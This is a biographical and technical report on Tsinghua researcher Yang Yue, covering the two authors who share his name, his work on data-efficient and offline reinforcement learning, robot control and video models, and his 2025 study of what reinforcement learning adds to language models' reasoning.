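# Yang Yue: Tsinghua researcher on reinforcement learning and reasoning

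## Yang Yue's training, laboratory and collaborators

Yang Yue (乐洋) is a machine-learning researcher from Tsinghua University in Beijing. He has worked in LeapLab, Gao Huang's research group in the university's Department of Automation. His papers cover data-efficient learning, robot control, video models and the reasoning of large language models.

Yue is cited mostly for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025), which questioned whether reinforcement learning gives language models new reasoning abilities. The method rewards a model for correct answers, and developers of models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had used it to make large gains in mathematics and programming. Many researchers took these gains as evidence that the models were acquiring new abilities, much as game-playing programs had discovered new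 strategies in Go. Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the versions from before this training solved more problems when both were given hundreds of attempts. The paper was runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's main conferences.

### Two authors with the same name

The 2025 study lists two people named Yang Yue, as first and sixth author. Their Chinese names differ by one character but are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet. The closing slide of the NeurIPS talk shows the first author's name as 乐洋 and the sixth author's as 乐阳.

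The repeated name looks like a typing error, and some citations mistakenly remove it. Rui Lu, the third author, has a web page for Yue and colleagues' study that lists only seven of the eight names, leaving out the second Yang Yue. *Absolute Zero* (2025), a later paper on language models that write their own training problems, also lists the name twice. A search by name alone therefore mixes two researchers' work, and so does any citation count based on such a search.

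The *Yang Yue* profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, is the best guide to which papers are whose. It lists seven papers, dated from June 2023 to May 2025. These include the two with both names, so the list could in principle belong to either author, but the account's other contents point fairly clearly to the study's lead author. Its owner has released DeeR-VLA, a robot-control model, and phyworld, a dataset from research on video models. Those match the interests listed for the lead author on the study's project page: reasoning in language models, "generalized world models" (models that predict how a scene will change) and vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The account also holds a version of Geometry3K, the set of geometry problems on which the 2025 study trained its image-reading model.

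Huang's publication list also includes several papers by a "Yang Yue" whose name is not given in Chinese characters, which makes them harder to attribute. Three of them, AdaFocus V2, AdaFocus V3 and EfficientTrain, are about efficient image and video recognition, and in each Yang Yue shares first authorship with Yulin Wang. This report does not attribute them to 乐洋 because nothing on the profile connects him with that work. Rui Lu worked on both EfficientTrain and the 2025 study, but a shared co-author within one laboratory is weak evidence that the two Yang Yues are the same person.

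### The methods he studies

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its own actions. Take a program that learns an Atari game. It receives an image of the screen (the state), chooses a button (the action) and collects points (the reward). Its rule for choosing is the policy. Training aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards, in which a discount factor γ, at most 1, usually makes later rewards count for less:

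G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Many RL algorithms estimate a Q-value for each action, which is the expected return if the program takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. If the Q-values are accurate, the program only has to pick the action with the highest one.

Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022) noted in *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that leading algorithms needed billions of frames to reach human level at simple video games, an impractical amount for a robot or a self-driving car. Their approach was to learn more from a small number of interactions.

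In offline RL, the program learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience, such as the logs of a robot someone else operated, with no new interaction during training. This is inexpensive and safe, but the program cannot test its estimates by acting on them. A program that overrates an action in a live game will try it, lose points and lower its estimate. In offline training, a mistaken Q-value for an action missing from the records can persist or grow.

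A language model, by contrast, already knows a good deal before RL begins. A base model is a language model as it stands before the RL stage under study, so its earlier training can vary. In the mathematics experiments of the 2025 study, the base models had only been pretrained, meaning they had learned to predict text. For programming and visual problems, Yue and colleagues started from models already trained to follow instructions, because open-source developers had found RL unstable and less effective without that training.

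The form of RL in question is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer. Suppose the problem is 17 × 6. The model writes out some reasoning and a final answer. If the answer is 102, the checker returns a reward of 1; if it is 112, the reward is 0, however sensible the steps before it. For programming problems the checker runs the model's code on unit tests, which are small trials with known results. Training then makes rewarded responses more likely and unrewarded ones less likely. Formally, it adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise

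J(θ) = E[r], with r equal to 0 or 1,

where the average runs over the training problems and over the model's own responses to them.

Developers can run RLVR on a large scale because no person has to grade the responses. The checker doesn't assess the reasoning, so a response with a faulty argument that reaches the right final number by luck earns the full reward. Yue and colleagues had to read samples by hand to find out how often that happened. More importantly for their argument, the model learns from its own attempts, so a problem it never solves gives it no success to build on.

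Distillation avoids that limit by training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. One of the models in the 2025 study was made this way. Its developers had DeepSeek-R1 write long worked solutions, then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on them. The smaller model could therefore learn from solutions it might never have produced itself.

### Training and positions

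Yue's documented career begins with the 2022 paper on data-efficient learning. It lists him at Tsinghua's Department of Automation and at Sea AI Lab, the research laboratory of the Singapore internet company Sea. According to a footnote, he did the work as an intern at the lab. The paper appeared in 2023 at AAAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence.

This paper is probably by 乐洋, although his Hugging Face profile does not include it. Its subject fits his later research better than it fits the image-recognition papers published under the same name. The 2025 study he led also cites it as an example of traditional RL, but both namesakes co-wrote that study, so the citation is not proof.

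By April 2025 he was in LeapLab. The study's project page from that month includes a note that he "is seeking a Ph.D. visit" (a stay at another institution), which implies that he was still a doctoral student. He was also looking for companies to work with, and asked for freedom to pursue basic questions and "abundant resources". He presented the study at NeurIPS 2025 under the affiliation "Tsinghua University", his latest position on record. There is no date on record for the start of his doctorate or for any graduation.

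His Hugging Face account also belongs to two organisations on the site, LeapLab and MagIC Research. MagIC Research hosts a copy of the phyworld data.

### LeapLab, Gao Huang and Shiji Song

Gao Huang received his doctorate in machine learning from Tsinghua in 2015 and spent three years as a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell University. He became known for DenseNet, an image-recognition network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in the same block. The DenseNet paper won a best paper award in 2017 at CVPR, the main computer-vision conference. Huang had 105,000 citations on Google Scholar, 62,000 of them for DenseNet, according to 程 (2026), *ICML放榜！清华阿里拿下最高奖，谷歌DeepMind再封经典*, a July 2026 news report on the prizes at the machine-learning conference ICML. At the time, he was a tenured associate professor in the Department of Automation and a researcher at Tsinghua's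 Institute for AI Industry Research.

Huang describes his interests as efficient deep learning, dynamic neural networks (which adjust how much they compute to the input), learning with limited data, and reinforcement learning (RL). Yue's early topics fit these interests. In 2023, Huang co-authored three papers on offline RL or the step from offline to live learning, and one on world models for RL. A student interested in RL with little data would have had colleagues working on the same problem.

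The group has continued to work on questions close to those of the 2025 study. One of the two outstanding papers at ICML 2026 came from Huang's team and concerned diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a text in any order. 程 reported the team's finding that this freedom hurts performance on mathematics and programming problems, because the models leave the uncertain words where a solution could branch until later and so cover fewer solutions. Yue's study raises the same concern about RL training.

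Shiji Song is listed seventh of eight authors on the 2025 study, just before Huang, and is also affiliated with LeapLab. Song and Huang have worked together on RL since at least 2019, when they co-authored a paper on speeding up deep RL algorithms. Machine-learning papers usually list senior researchers at the end, so Song's regular place beside Huang suggests a senior role in the group's research.

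### Collaborators

Bingyi Kang is the earliest of Yue's recurring co-authors. Kang worked at Sea AI Lab and was the corresponding author of the 2022 paper. Both names also appear on *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, a NeurIPS 2023 paper about Q-values that grow without limit during offline training. Huang lists Yang Yue, Rui Lu and Kang as joint first authors. The main reason to credit this paper to 乐洋 too is that Kang worked on both papers and they share a subject.

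Rui Lu worked with Yue first on offline RL and later on language models. Lu had earlier worked on RL theory, with a 2022 paper on what a learner can provably carry over from one task to another. Andrew Zhao, fourth author of the 2025 study, had worked on agents, meaning systems that act over many steps. Zhao was first author of the paper on ExpeL, a method for language-model agents to learn from past experience, and of a 2022 paper on RL without external rewards. Zhaokai Wang, the fifth author, was at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and was the only one of the eight authors from outside Tsinghua.

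Zhiqi Chen shared first authorship of the 2025 study with Yue. The paper, which received a prize from NeurIPS, lists the two as equal contributors and Yue alone as project lead, but does not specify how they divided the experiments or the writing. Chen was an undergraduate at the time. According to Chen's own page, Chen began a degree in automation at Tsinghua in 2023 and a research internship at LeapLab, with Huang as adviser, in 2025.

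### Main papers and releases

| Date | Work | Subject | Yue's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | *Value-Consistent Representation Learning* | RL with little data | First author, as an intern at Sea AI Lab (probable attribution) |
| 2023 | *Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, on Huang's list | Runaway value estimates in offline RL | Joint first author with Lu and Kang (probable attribution) |
| November 2024 | DeeR-VLA, on Hugging Face | Robot control | Released the model from his own account |
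| November 2024 | phyworld, on Hugging Face | Video models | Released the data from his own account |
| April 2025 | *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* | What RLVR adds to a base model | Project lead and joint first author with Chen |
| May 2025 | *Absolute Zero* | Language models that set their own problems | Co-author, as is the second Yang Yue |

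## Early work on data-efficient learning, robot control and video models

Yang Yue is almost certainly the first author of the 2022 paper on data-efficient learning. The paper lists the same personal email address for its first author as a 2023 paper on offline RL, which also has Yang Yue as first author. The code for the 2023 paper is in the GitHub account that 乐洋's Hugging Face profile links to.

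### Learning from few interactions

A program that learns a video game from the screen has to work out which pixels matter and which actions earn points, and the score gives it little information about either. That information is enough over billions of frames, but the standard algorithms of the time did badly when limited to 100,000 steps.

Researchers therefore gave their programs extra training tasks. One of the strongest methods, Self-Predictive Representations (SPR), trained a network to compress each screen into a list of numbers and to predict the lists for the following screens from the player's actions. Yue and colleagues objected that this task favours visual detail, whether or not it matters to the game. Two almost identical screens can lead to very different scores, for instance if a ball is about to hit the edge of a paddle in one and just miss it in the other. A moving background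 changes many pixels but may not matter to the game.

Their method, Value-Consistent Representation Learning (VCR), kept SPR's predictor but added a second test of its predictions. Starting from the current screen, the network imagines the next five states, using the actions that the program really took. It also encodes the five screens that really followed. The part of the network that estimates Q-values then rates every available action in each imagined state and in its real counterpart, and training shrinks the gap between the two sets of ratings:

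d = average over actions a of [Q(imagined state, a) − target(a)]²

If the real state is worth 8 points when the player moves left and 2 when the player moves right, an imagined state with the same two values is perfect by this measure, even if it barely resembles the real one. Yue and his colleagues kept SPR's original test alongside the new one because value estimates are poor early in training.

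The choice of target mattered a great deal. For actions the program did not take, VCR uses the network's current estimate for the real state. For the action it did take, VCR uses a newer estimate based on the rewards that followed. If it used the current estimate there too, ordinary Q-learning would move that action's value towards the new evidence while the consistency test pulled it back.

Yue and colleagues tested VCR on Atari 100K, a benchmark of 26 games with 100,000 steps of play in each. A score of 0% matches random play and 100% matches a human player, and the reported figure averages the middle half of all runs. VCR scored 39.7%, against 33.7% for SPR and 37.4% for PlayVirtual, another extension of SPR. When VCR used the simpler target for every action, it scored 34.0%, so nearly all of its gain over SPR depended on the choice of target. They also tested whether reward prediction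 or more examples for ordinary Q-learning could explain the gain. Adding reward prediction to SPR raised its score only to 35.4%, and adding the examples lowered it to 27.2%.

On six simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as swinging up a pole, VCR had the best overall score after 100,000 steps, with 745 out of 1,000 against 700 for SPR. After 500,000 steps the advantage was gone, and several methods scored within a few points of one another.

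VCR set a record only among methods that do not search ahead through possible moves. EfficientZero, which does search ahead, had already exceeded human-level performance on Atari 100K. Yue and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it needed about ten times as much computation.

### Learning from other players' records

Yue's next papers studied offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recorded data without live interaction. To guard against actions whose value they overestimate, many offline algorithms keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, the mix of choices that produced the records. This steers the program away from actions the records don't cover, but it also leads the program to repeat poor choices in the data.

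*Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning via Data Rebalancing* (Yue, Kang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a situation where the records show action A 20% of the time, action B 80% of the time and action C never. A leads to much higher returns than B. An algorithm that copies these proportions avoids C, as intended, but also chooses B more often than A.

Their remedy was to draw the recorded steps unevenly during training, so that steps from successful attempts come up more often. To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose that attempts containing A have a return of 0.9, on a scale from the worst attempt in the data (0) to the best (1), and attempts containing B have a return of 0.1. Multiplying each action's frequency by its return gives:

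- A: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- B: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- C: 0, because the records contain no examples to draw

A now makes up 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%, of the examples the algorithm trains on in this situation. A policy that copied them would have an average return of 0.65, up from 0.26. The constraint is as strong as before and still rules out C, but it now steers the program towards better behaviour.

Yue and colleagues called the method ReD. It took fewer than ten lines of code and added about a minute to a 28-minute training run. They tested it on nine simulated walking, running and hopping tasks from D4RL, then a standard offline benchmark, where a score of 100 on a task matches expert performance. ReD raised the total score of IQL, then one of the best algorithms available, from 682.7 to 726.2, and improved three other algorithms by 36 to 45 points. Most of the gain came from datasets that mixed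 good and bad attempts, as one would expect, since there is little to reweight when all the attempts are about equally good.

ReD failed badly in one kind of task. In a large maze where a simulated four-legged robot earned 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, it cut IQL's score from 42.3 to 14.6. The researchers argued that the program needs failed attempts to learn which positions are worth more than others, and ReD had made those attempts rarer. They raised the score to 49.2 by training first on evenly sampled data and then adjusting part of the network with ReD.

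Yue, Kang and colleagues (2023) developed this into a more general method, ODPR, in *Decoupled Prioritized Resampling for Offline RL*. The algorithm draws steps evenly when it estimates values, but draws the better steps more often when it improves the policy or applies the constraint. This separation was essential on six maze tasks, where IQL scored 366.7 in total without ODPR, 392.2 with it, and only 145.0 when it also favored the better steps in estimating values.

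The main version of ODPR also rates individual steps, where ReD had rated whole attempts. Imagine two recorded attempts of two steps each. In the first, only the opening step earns a point; in the second, only the final step does. Both attempts have a return of 1, so ReD cannot choose between them. ODPR picks out the good step from each, and together they make an attempt worth 2. To rate a step, it adds the reward to the estimated value of the next state and subtracts the estimated value of the current one:

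advantage = r + V(next state) − V(current state)

It then reweights the data, estimates the values again and repeats the process, usually three to five times.

ODPR raised the total on the nine movement tasks for all five algorithms that the authors tried:

| Algorithm | Even draw | Weighted by whole attempt | Weighted by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (plain imitation) | 476.8 | 542.2 | 683.6 |
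| TD3+BC | 667.7 | 707.3 | 734.1 |
| CQL | 681.0 | 714.9 | 714.1 |
| IQL | 682.1 | 726.7 | 727.8 |
| OnestepRL | 655.0 | 685.6 | 702.5 |

Plain imitation gained the most from step weighting, which brought it level with the unweighted versions of the more elaborate algorithms. TD3+BC, which has an explicit imitation term, rose from third to first among the other four. Both results support the idea that the records had limited the algorithms' performance. Training TD3+BC for twice as long barely changed its score, so the extra computation does not explain the gain.

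The clearest improvement was on a dataset for a two-legged walker that mixed expert attempts with random ones. TD3+BC scored 25.6 with uniform sampling and 110.4 with ODPR. Yue and colleagues also proved that reweighting the data by advantage gives a behaviour policy at least as good as the original. They could not guarantee that the final learned policy would be better, and on a few tasks it was worse.

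Yue was fourth of five authors on *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Kang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), which examined 20 implementation choices and compared eight algorithms under the same conditions. An algorithm's success depended heavily on the kind of data, and some earlier conclusions reflected the dataset researchers happened to use.

### Making a robot's model stop early

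In 2024 Yue moved on to large pretrained models. The earliest language-model paper on his profile, *Model Surgery* (2024), describes a way to change a model's behaviour, such as its tendency to produce toxic text, without the usual retraining. The method finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the behaviour, then adds a multiple of that direction to selected weights. The tests used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

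*DeeR-VLA* (Yue, Wang et al., 2024), a NeurIPS paper on a robot-control system, lists him and Yulin Wang as equal first authors. This makes it somewhat more likely that 乐洋 was also Wang's co-author on the AdaFocus video-recognition papers, although Wang could have worked with both researchers named Yang Yue.

A vision-language-action model has to run again for every small movement, which is a problem for a robot with limited computing power and battery life. Yue and colleagues started from RoboFlamingo, which passes its input through the 24 layers of a language model in turn. The robot completed 78.9% of its subtasks with all 24 layers and 75.7% with only six, which needed a quarter of the computation. Most moments in a task were evidently easy enough for a small model, so they designed DeeR to choose how many layers to use for each movement.

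It works as follows:

1. The camera images and the written instruction enter the language model, whose layers form several consecutive groups. There is an exit after each group.
2. At an exit, a small additional network turns the model's intermediate result into a movement. Six numbers describe the position and angle of the gripper, and a seventh opens or closes it. This network also remembers recent steps.
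3. DeeR compares the movement with the one it would have made at the previous exit. If the two are close enough, it stops and the robot moves. Otherwise, the next group of layers runs. At the last exit it always stops.

The test for stopping at exit i is

‖actionᵢ − actionᵢ₋₁‖ < ηᵢ,

where ηᵢ is a threshold. The reasoning is that if more layers have hardly changed the answer, further layers probably won't either. Earlier systems with exits often stopped when the model gave one answer a high probability. That was no use here, because the gripper's position is a set of continuous numbers and comes without a probability.

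The thresholds determine how much computation the robot uses, and DeeR calculates them from a budget. For example, if two exits use 5 and 15 units of computation and the budget allows an average of 7, then 80% of movements have to stop at the first exit, since 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7. DeeR uses recorded demonstrations to find the threshold that produces this share. With more exits, DeeR sets the thresholds so that the same fraction of the remaining movements stops at each one. Limits on memory or maximum delay rule out the later exits. If the robot can practise, an automatic search tries different thresholds and keeps those with the best success rate. The budget can change later without retraining.

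The small network had to handle results from any depth, so exits were picked at random during training and each was given its own temporary network. Without the temporary networks, performance on the largest dataset fell by about a third.

The test was CALVIN, in which a simulated robot arm receives chains of five instructions, such as moving a sliding door or stacking blocks. The score is the average number of instructions the arm completes in a row. RoboFlamingo++ is the authors' own reproduction of RoboFlamingo. The last two columns give the number of operations the language model performs per movement, in billions.

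| Setting | Score, RoboFlamingo++ | Score, DeeR | Computation, RoboFlamingo++ | Computation, DeeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested in one environment | 2.71 | 2.83 | 31.2 | 8.6 |
| Trained in four environments, tested in one of them | 4.07 | 4.13 | 31.2 | 10.0 |
| Trained in three environments, tested in a fourth | 2.59 | 2.82 | 31.2 | 12.5 |

DeeR matched the original's score with 5.2 to 6.5 times less computation and 2 to 6 times less memory. The language model took 17.5 milliseconds per movement instead of 55 on the same graphics card. DeeR used few layers while the arm moved towards an object and more when it had to lift a block or put one down.

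These figures cover only the language model. DeeR left the part that processes images unchanged, and that part also needs a good deal of computation. Yue and colleagues tested DeeR only in simulation, so they did not show that it works on a physical robot.

### Do video models learn physics?

VCR had relied on a network that predicts what happens next. By 2024, many researchers hoped that video generators could do this for the whole visible world and so serve as simulators for robots and self-driving cars. OpenAI had presented its video generator Sora as a step towards such simulators. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether these models can learn the laws of motion from video alone. Kang and Yue contributed equally and are listed alphabetically. The paper appeared at ICML in 2025 and lists Yue at both ByteDance Research and Tsinghua.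 Kang had moved to ByteDance Research from Sea AI Lab.

Real videos are too messy for a precise answer, so the researchers simulated their own. In each clip, a ball moved at constant speed, two balls collided, or a ball flew in an arc under gravity. The researchers trained video models with the same general design as Sora on up to 3 million of these clips. They then gave each model the first three frames of a clip, which are enough to work out the speed, and had it generate the rest. A program measured the balls' speeds in the generated video and compared them with the correct ones.

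When sizes and speeds were within the range of the training data, the models were nearly perfect. For a ball at constant speed, the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 for the largest, close to the 0.010 error from measuring the speed in a correct video.

When sizes or speeds were outside that range, the same large model had an error of 0.427, about 35 times as high. More data did not consistently reduce the error. A medium-sized model's error fell from 0.433 with 30,000 videos to 0.328 with 300,000, then rose to 0.358 with 3 million.

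The third test used new combinations of familiar objects. Each scene had four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, which fell and knocked into one another. The researchers kept ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. Human judges found that 67% of the model's test videos broke the laws of physics when it had trained on six combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30 and 10% when it had trained on 60. A smaller model trained on all 60 had a rate of 24%.

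Kang and colleagues concluded that developers should aim for more varied combinations, not just more video. The offline RL papers had reached a similar conclusion about the importance of a dataset's contents. However, the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, because each new combination also added 100,000 videos.

The researchers ran experiments to find out why the models failed under unfamiliar conditions. In one, they trained a model only on videos of fast balls moving left or right. When shown a slow ball moving right, the model sometimes made it reverse direction. This breaks the laws of motion, but it could happen if the model was copying the most similar training video, because a slow ball moving right is fairly close in velocity to a ball moving left. A model trained only on balls moving right never made this mistake.

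Another model was trained on red balls and blue squares. Given a red square, it turned the square into a ball as soon as the opening frames ended, and it made this kind of switch in all 1,400 test cases. It had evidently matched the object to its training data by colour, then given it the shape that went with that colour. Similar experiments with other pairs of properties showed a consistent order in which the models preserved colour most reliably, followed by size, speed and shape.

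The models could fill small gaps in their training data. When the data contained only very slow and very fast balls, medium-speed balls drifted towards one speed or the other, but when the gap was narrower, most of them kept the right speed. A model that copies from similar cases can therefore appear to have learned a physical law, as long as its training cases are close together.

These models learned motion from scratch, and a later study suggests that this matters. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six large video models, already trained on general video, to show a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Given two seconds of prior motion, five of the six even reproduced the slightly longer time that real pendulums take over wider swings. This effect accounted for less than 1% of the motion in the training videos, measured by squared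 displacement.

The study also tested directly whether the models were copying their training examples. The pendulums in training had effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and Li and colleagues tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. A model that copied its nearest training case would have shown the lamp swinging at the pace of a 0.81- or 1.51-metre pendulum. Three of the adapted models went beyond the training range in the right direction in every trial, and a fourth did so in at least 33 of 36. Two models that the team trained from scratch on the same lamp videos did so in only 14 to 18 of 36, even though they had fitted the familiar cases more closely.

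So the 2024 result seems to hold for models trained on only one narrow kind of video, but it does not extend to every video model. Broad earlier training can apparently help where more clips of the same balls did not. Collisions are still difficult. When Li and colleagues adapted one of the large models to show a block rocking on a shaking floor, the block lost less than a third of the speed it should have lost at each impact. *WorldPhy* (2026), a benchmark for robotics, likewise found persistent errors in how 13 video models handle contact between objects and the support that keeps them from falling.

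## The 2025 study of what reinforcement learning adds to a base model

In his video study, Yue had asked whether good results on familiar cases meant that a model had learned something general, and in his best-known study he asked a similar question about language models. In the team's NeurIPS talk, he illustrated the question with AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Human experts would hardly have considered its 37th move in the second game, which became the standard example of a program discovering a strategy on its own. Yue asked whether language models had also reached an "AlphaGo moment", or whether RLVR had only made them more reliable at using the ways of reasoning they already had.

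Yue had the idea for the study. In their statement of contributions, Yue and colleagues say he was the first to notice that base models could overtake their RL-trained versions. He also designed the experiments, ran some of them and was mainly responsible for writing the paper. Chen ran many of the experiments, including the comparisons of base and trained models, and the second Yang Yue helped train the image-reading model.

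The DeepSeekMath paper had already reported part of the pattern in one instruction-tuned model on two mathematics benchmarks, and another team had found it in a very small Qwen model. Yue's group set out to learn how general the pattern was.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

Average accuracy doesn't distinguish a model that solves every problem a little under half the time from one that solves half of the problems nearly always and the rest never. Both could get 45% of their attempts right, and more attempts would only make that average more precise.

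The study used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, it estimates the reasoning boundary, the set of problems the model can solve in a large but feasible number of attempts. Sampling efficiency, by contrast, is how few attempts the model needs to solve a problem inside that boundary.

An invented example with two problems shows how the two can move in opposite directions. A base model solves problem A with probability 0.2 per attempt and problem B with probability 0.02. After RL, the model solves A with probability 0.9 and never solves B. A model with success probability p solves a problem at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and averaging over A and B gives:

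| Attempts (k) | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

The RL model is four times as good on the first attempt, but the base model overtakes it at k = 9 and eventually solves both problems almost every time.

In a real test nobody knows these probabilities, and a single run of k attempts gives a noisy result. The usual remedy is to generate a larger number of answers, n, count the c correct ones and calculate

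pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, then average over the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random are all wrong. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, then pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, typically 128, 256 or 1,024. When k equals n, there are no extra answers to average over, so the formula gives 1 if any answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The estimates are therefore noisiest at the right-hand end of the curves, which is also where the base models do best.

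The limit to a feasible number of attempts is essential because even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. Yue and colleagues argued on the project page that training might find a solution that the base model produces once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, but would be very unlikely to find one that it produces once in ten billion.

### The models and the tests

Other groups had already released most of the RL-trained models, so the main work was to compare each with the model it started from.

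| Subject | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters; Qwen2.5-Math-7B; Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME24, AMC23 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista and MathVision, without multiple-choice questions |

The mathematics benchmarks range from school word problems (GSM8K) to AIME24, the 30 problems of a difficult American contest in 2024. Most of the trained models came from GRPO, an algorithm that generates a group of answers to the same problem and compares them with one another. Each answer's advantage, which decides how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

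Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. On problem B in the example above, the base model would get all eight wrong in 85% of groups.

The base and trained models received the same prompts, with no worked examples to help the base model. Both sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature controls how much the choice of words varies, and above 1.0 the base model's text became less coherent and its performance fell.

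Some correct answers could have been lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, where code has to pass every unit test. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model and the RL model each solved 25 such problems. The base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of its 25, and the RL model did so for 23.

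The researchers first removed AIME24 problems that the model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18. The base model had solved seven of the hardest ones. Its argument was valid for five, invalid for one and unclear for one. The RL model had solved six, four of them with a valid argument. These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole pattern, but the AIME sample is very small.

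Judging whether an argument is valid is also hard. The paper includes two AIME24 responses in which the base model's final answer is correct. One response is to a problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items, and the model reaches the right answer, 73, with the right equation. However, it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then gets 805 for a sum that should be 905, and the two mistakes cancel out. The method is sound, but a strict marker would not accept the working.

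### Base models catch up

The RL models were better at small k in all three subjects. Within tens to hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually went ahead. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Oat-Zero, an RL model trained for contest mathematics, began nearly 30 points ahead of its base model on AIME24 but lost that lead as k increased.

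RL can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it solves. On Minerva, RL moved many problems from a low success rate to nearly 100%, but it also increased the number with a success rate of zero.

Yue and colleagues then compared which problems the 7-billion-parameter models solved. They allowed 1,024 attempts at each AIME24 problem and 128 at each MATH500 problem.

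| Solved by | AIME24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 63.3% | 92.4% |
| Base model only | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| RL model only | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Neither | 23.3% | 3.0% |

On AIME24 the base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that the RL model solved. On MATH500 the base model solved 18 problems that the RL model did not, and the RL model solved five that the base model did not. Among the solved programming problems listed for one part of LiveCodeBench, both models solved 19, the base model alone solved four, and the RL model alone solved one. The problems the RL models solved were therefore nearly a subset of those the base models solved.

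Whether a problem counts as an exception depends on how many attempts the starting model gets. The developers of AceReason-Nemotron, another RL-trained model, had reported that it solved four AIME24 problems that its starting model failed in 64 attempts. When Yue and colleagues gave the starting model more attempts, it solved three of the four within 1,024 and the last after 5,120. By their definition, these problems had already been within its boundary. Someone who needs an answer quickly may still reasonably see the drop from thousands of attempts to 64 as a new ability.

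### Are the solutions already in the base model?

Two models can solve the same problem in different ways, so the overlap does not settle whether RL teaches new reasoning. To compare the reasoning itself, the researchers measured how predictable the RL model's responses were to the base model. The measure is perplexity. For a response of T tokens (words or pieces of words) to a problem x, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

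where P is the probability the base model gives to each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 1 means that every token was certain. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens each time.

Yue and colleagues picked two AIME24 problems at random and generated 16 responses to each from the base model and 16 from the RL model. The RL model's responses had perplexities under the base model in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, meaning they resembled the text the base model was most likely to write. Their perplexity also fell as training continued, which suggests that RL was concentrating the model on responses it was already likely to produce.

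The perplexity evidence is weaker than the comparison of solved problems. It covers only two problems, and perplexity is an average over a whole response. A solution could be almost entirely ordinary algebra and still depend on one step that the base model would hardly ever take, and that step would barely change the average.

Distillation gave a different result. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k tested. Yue and colleagues concluded that it had learned new reasoning patterns from the stronger model. The comparison also helps to validate their method, because it suggests that pass@k can detect an increase in the range of problems a model can solve.

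### Six algorithms and longer training

To test whether a better RL algorithm could avoid the problem, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO) on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. They kept another 821 problems for testing and used MATH500 as a test less closely related to the training data.

To compare the algorithms, they defined the sampling efficiency gap:

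gap = base model's pass@256 − RL model's pass@1

A gap of zero would mean the trained model scored as high in one attempt as the base model did in 256. On the Omni-MATH problems, the paper reports gaps from 42.6 points for RLOO to 43.9 for GRPO. Its detailed scores imply a somewhat wider range, from 41.0 for RLOO to 45.3 for ReMax. Either way, models trained with every algorithm scored far lower in one attempt than the base model did in 256. On the easier MATH500, the gap was only about 21 to 23 points.

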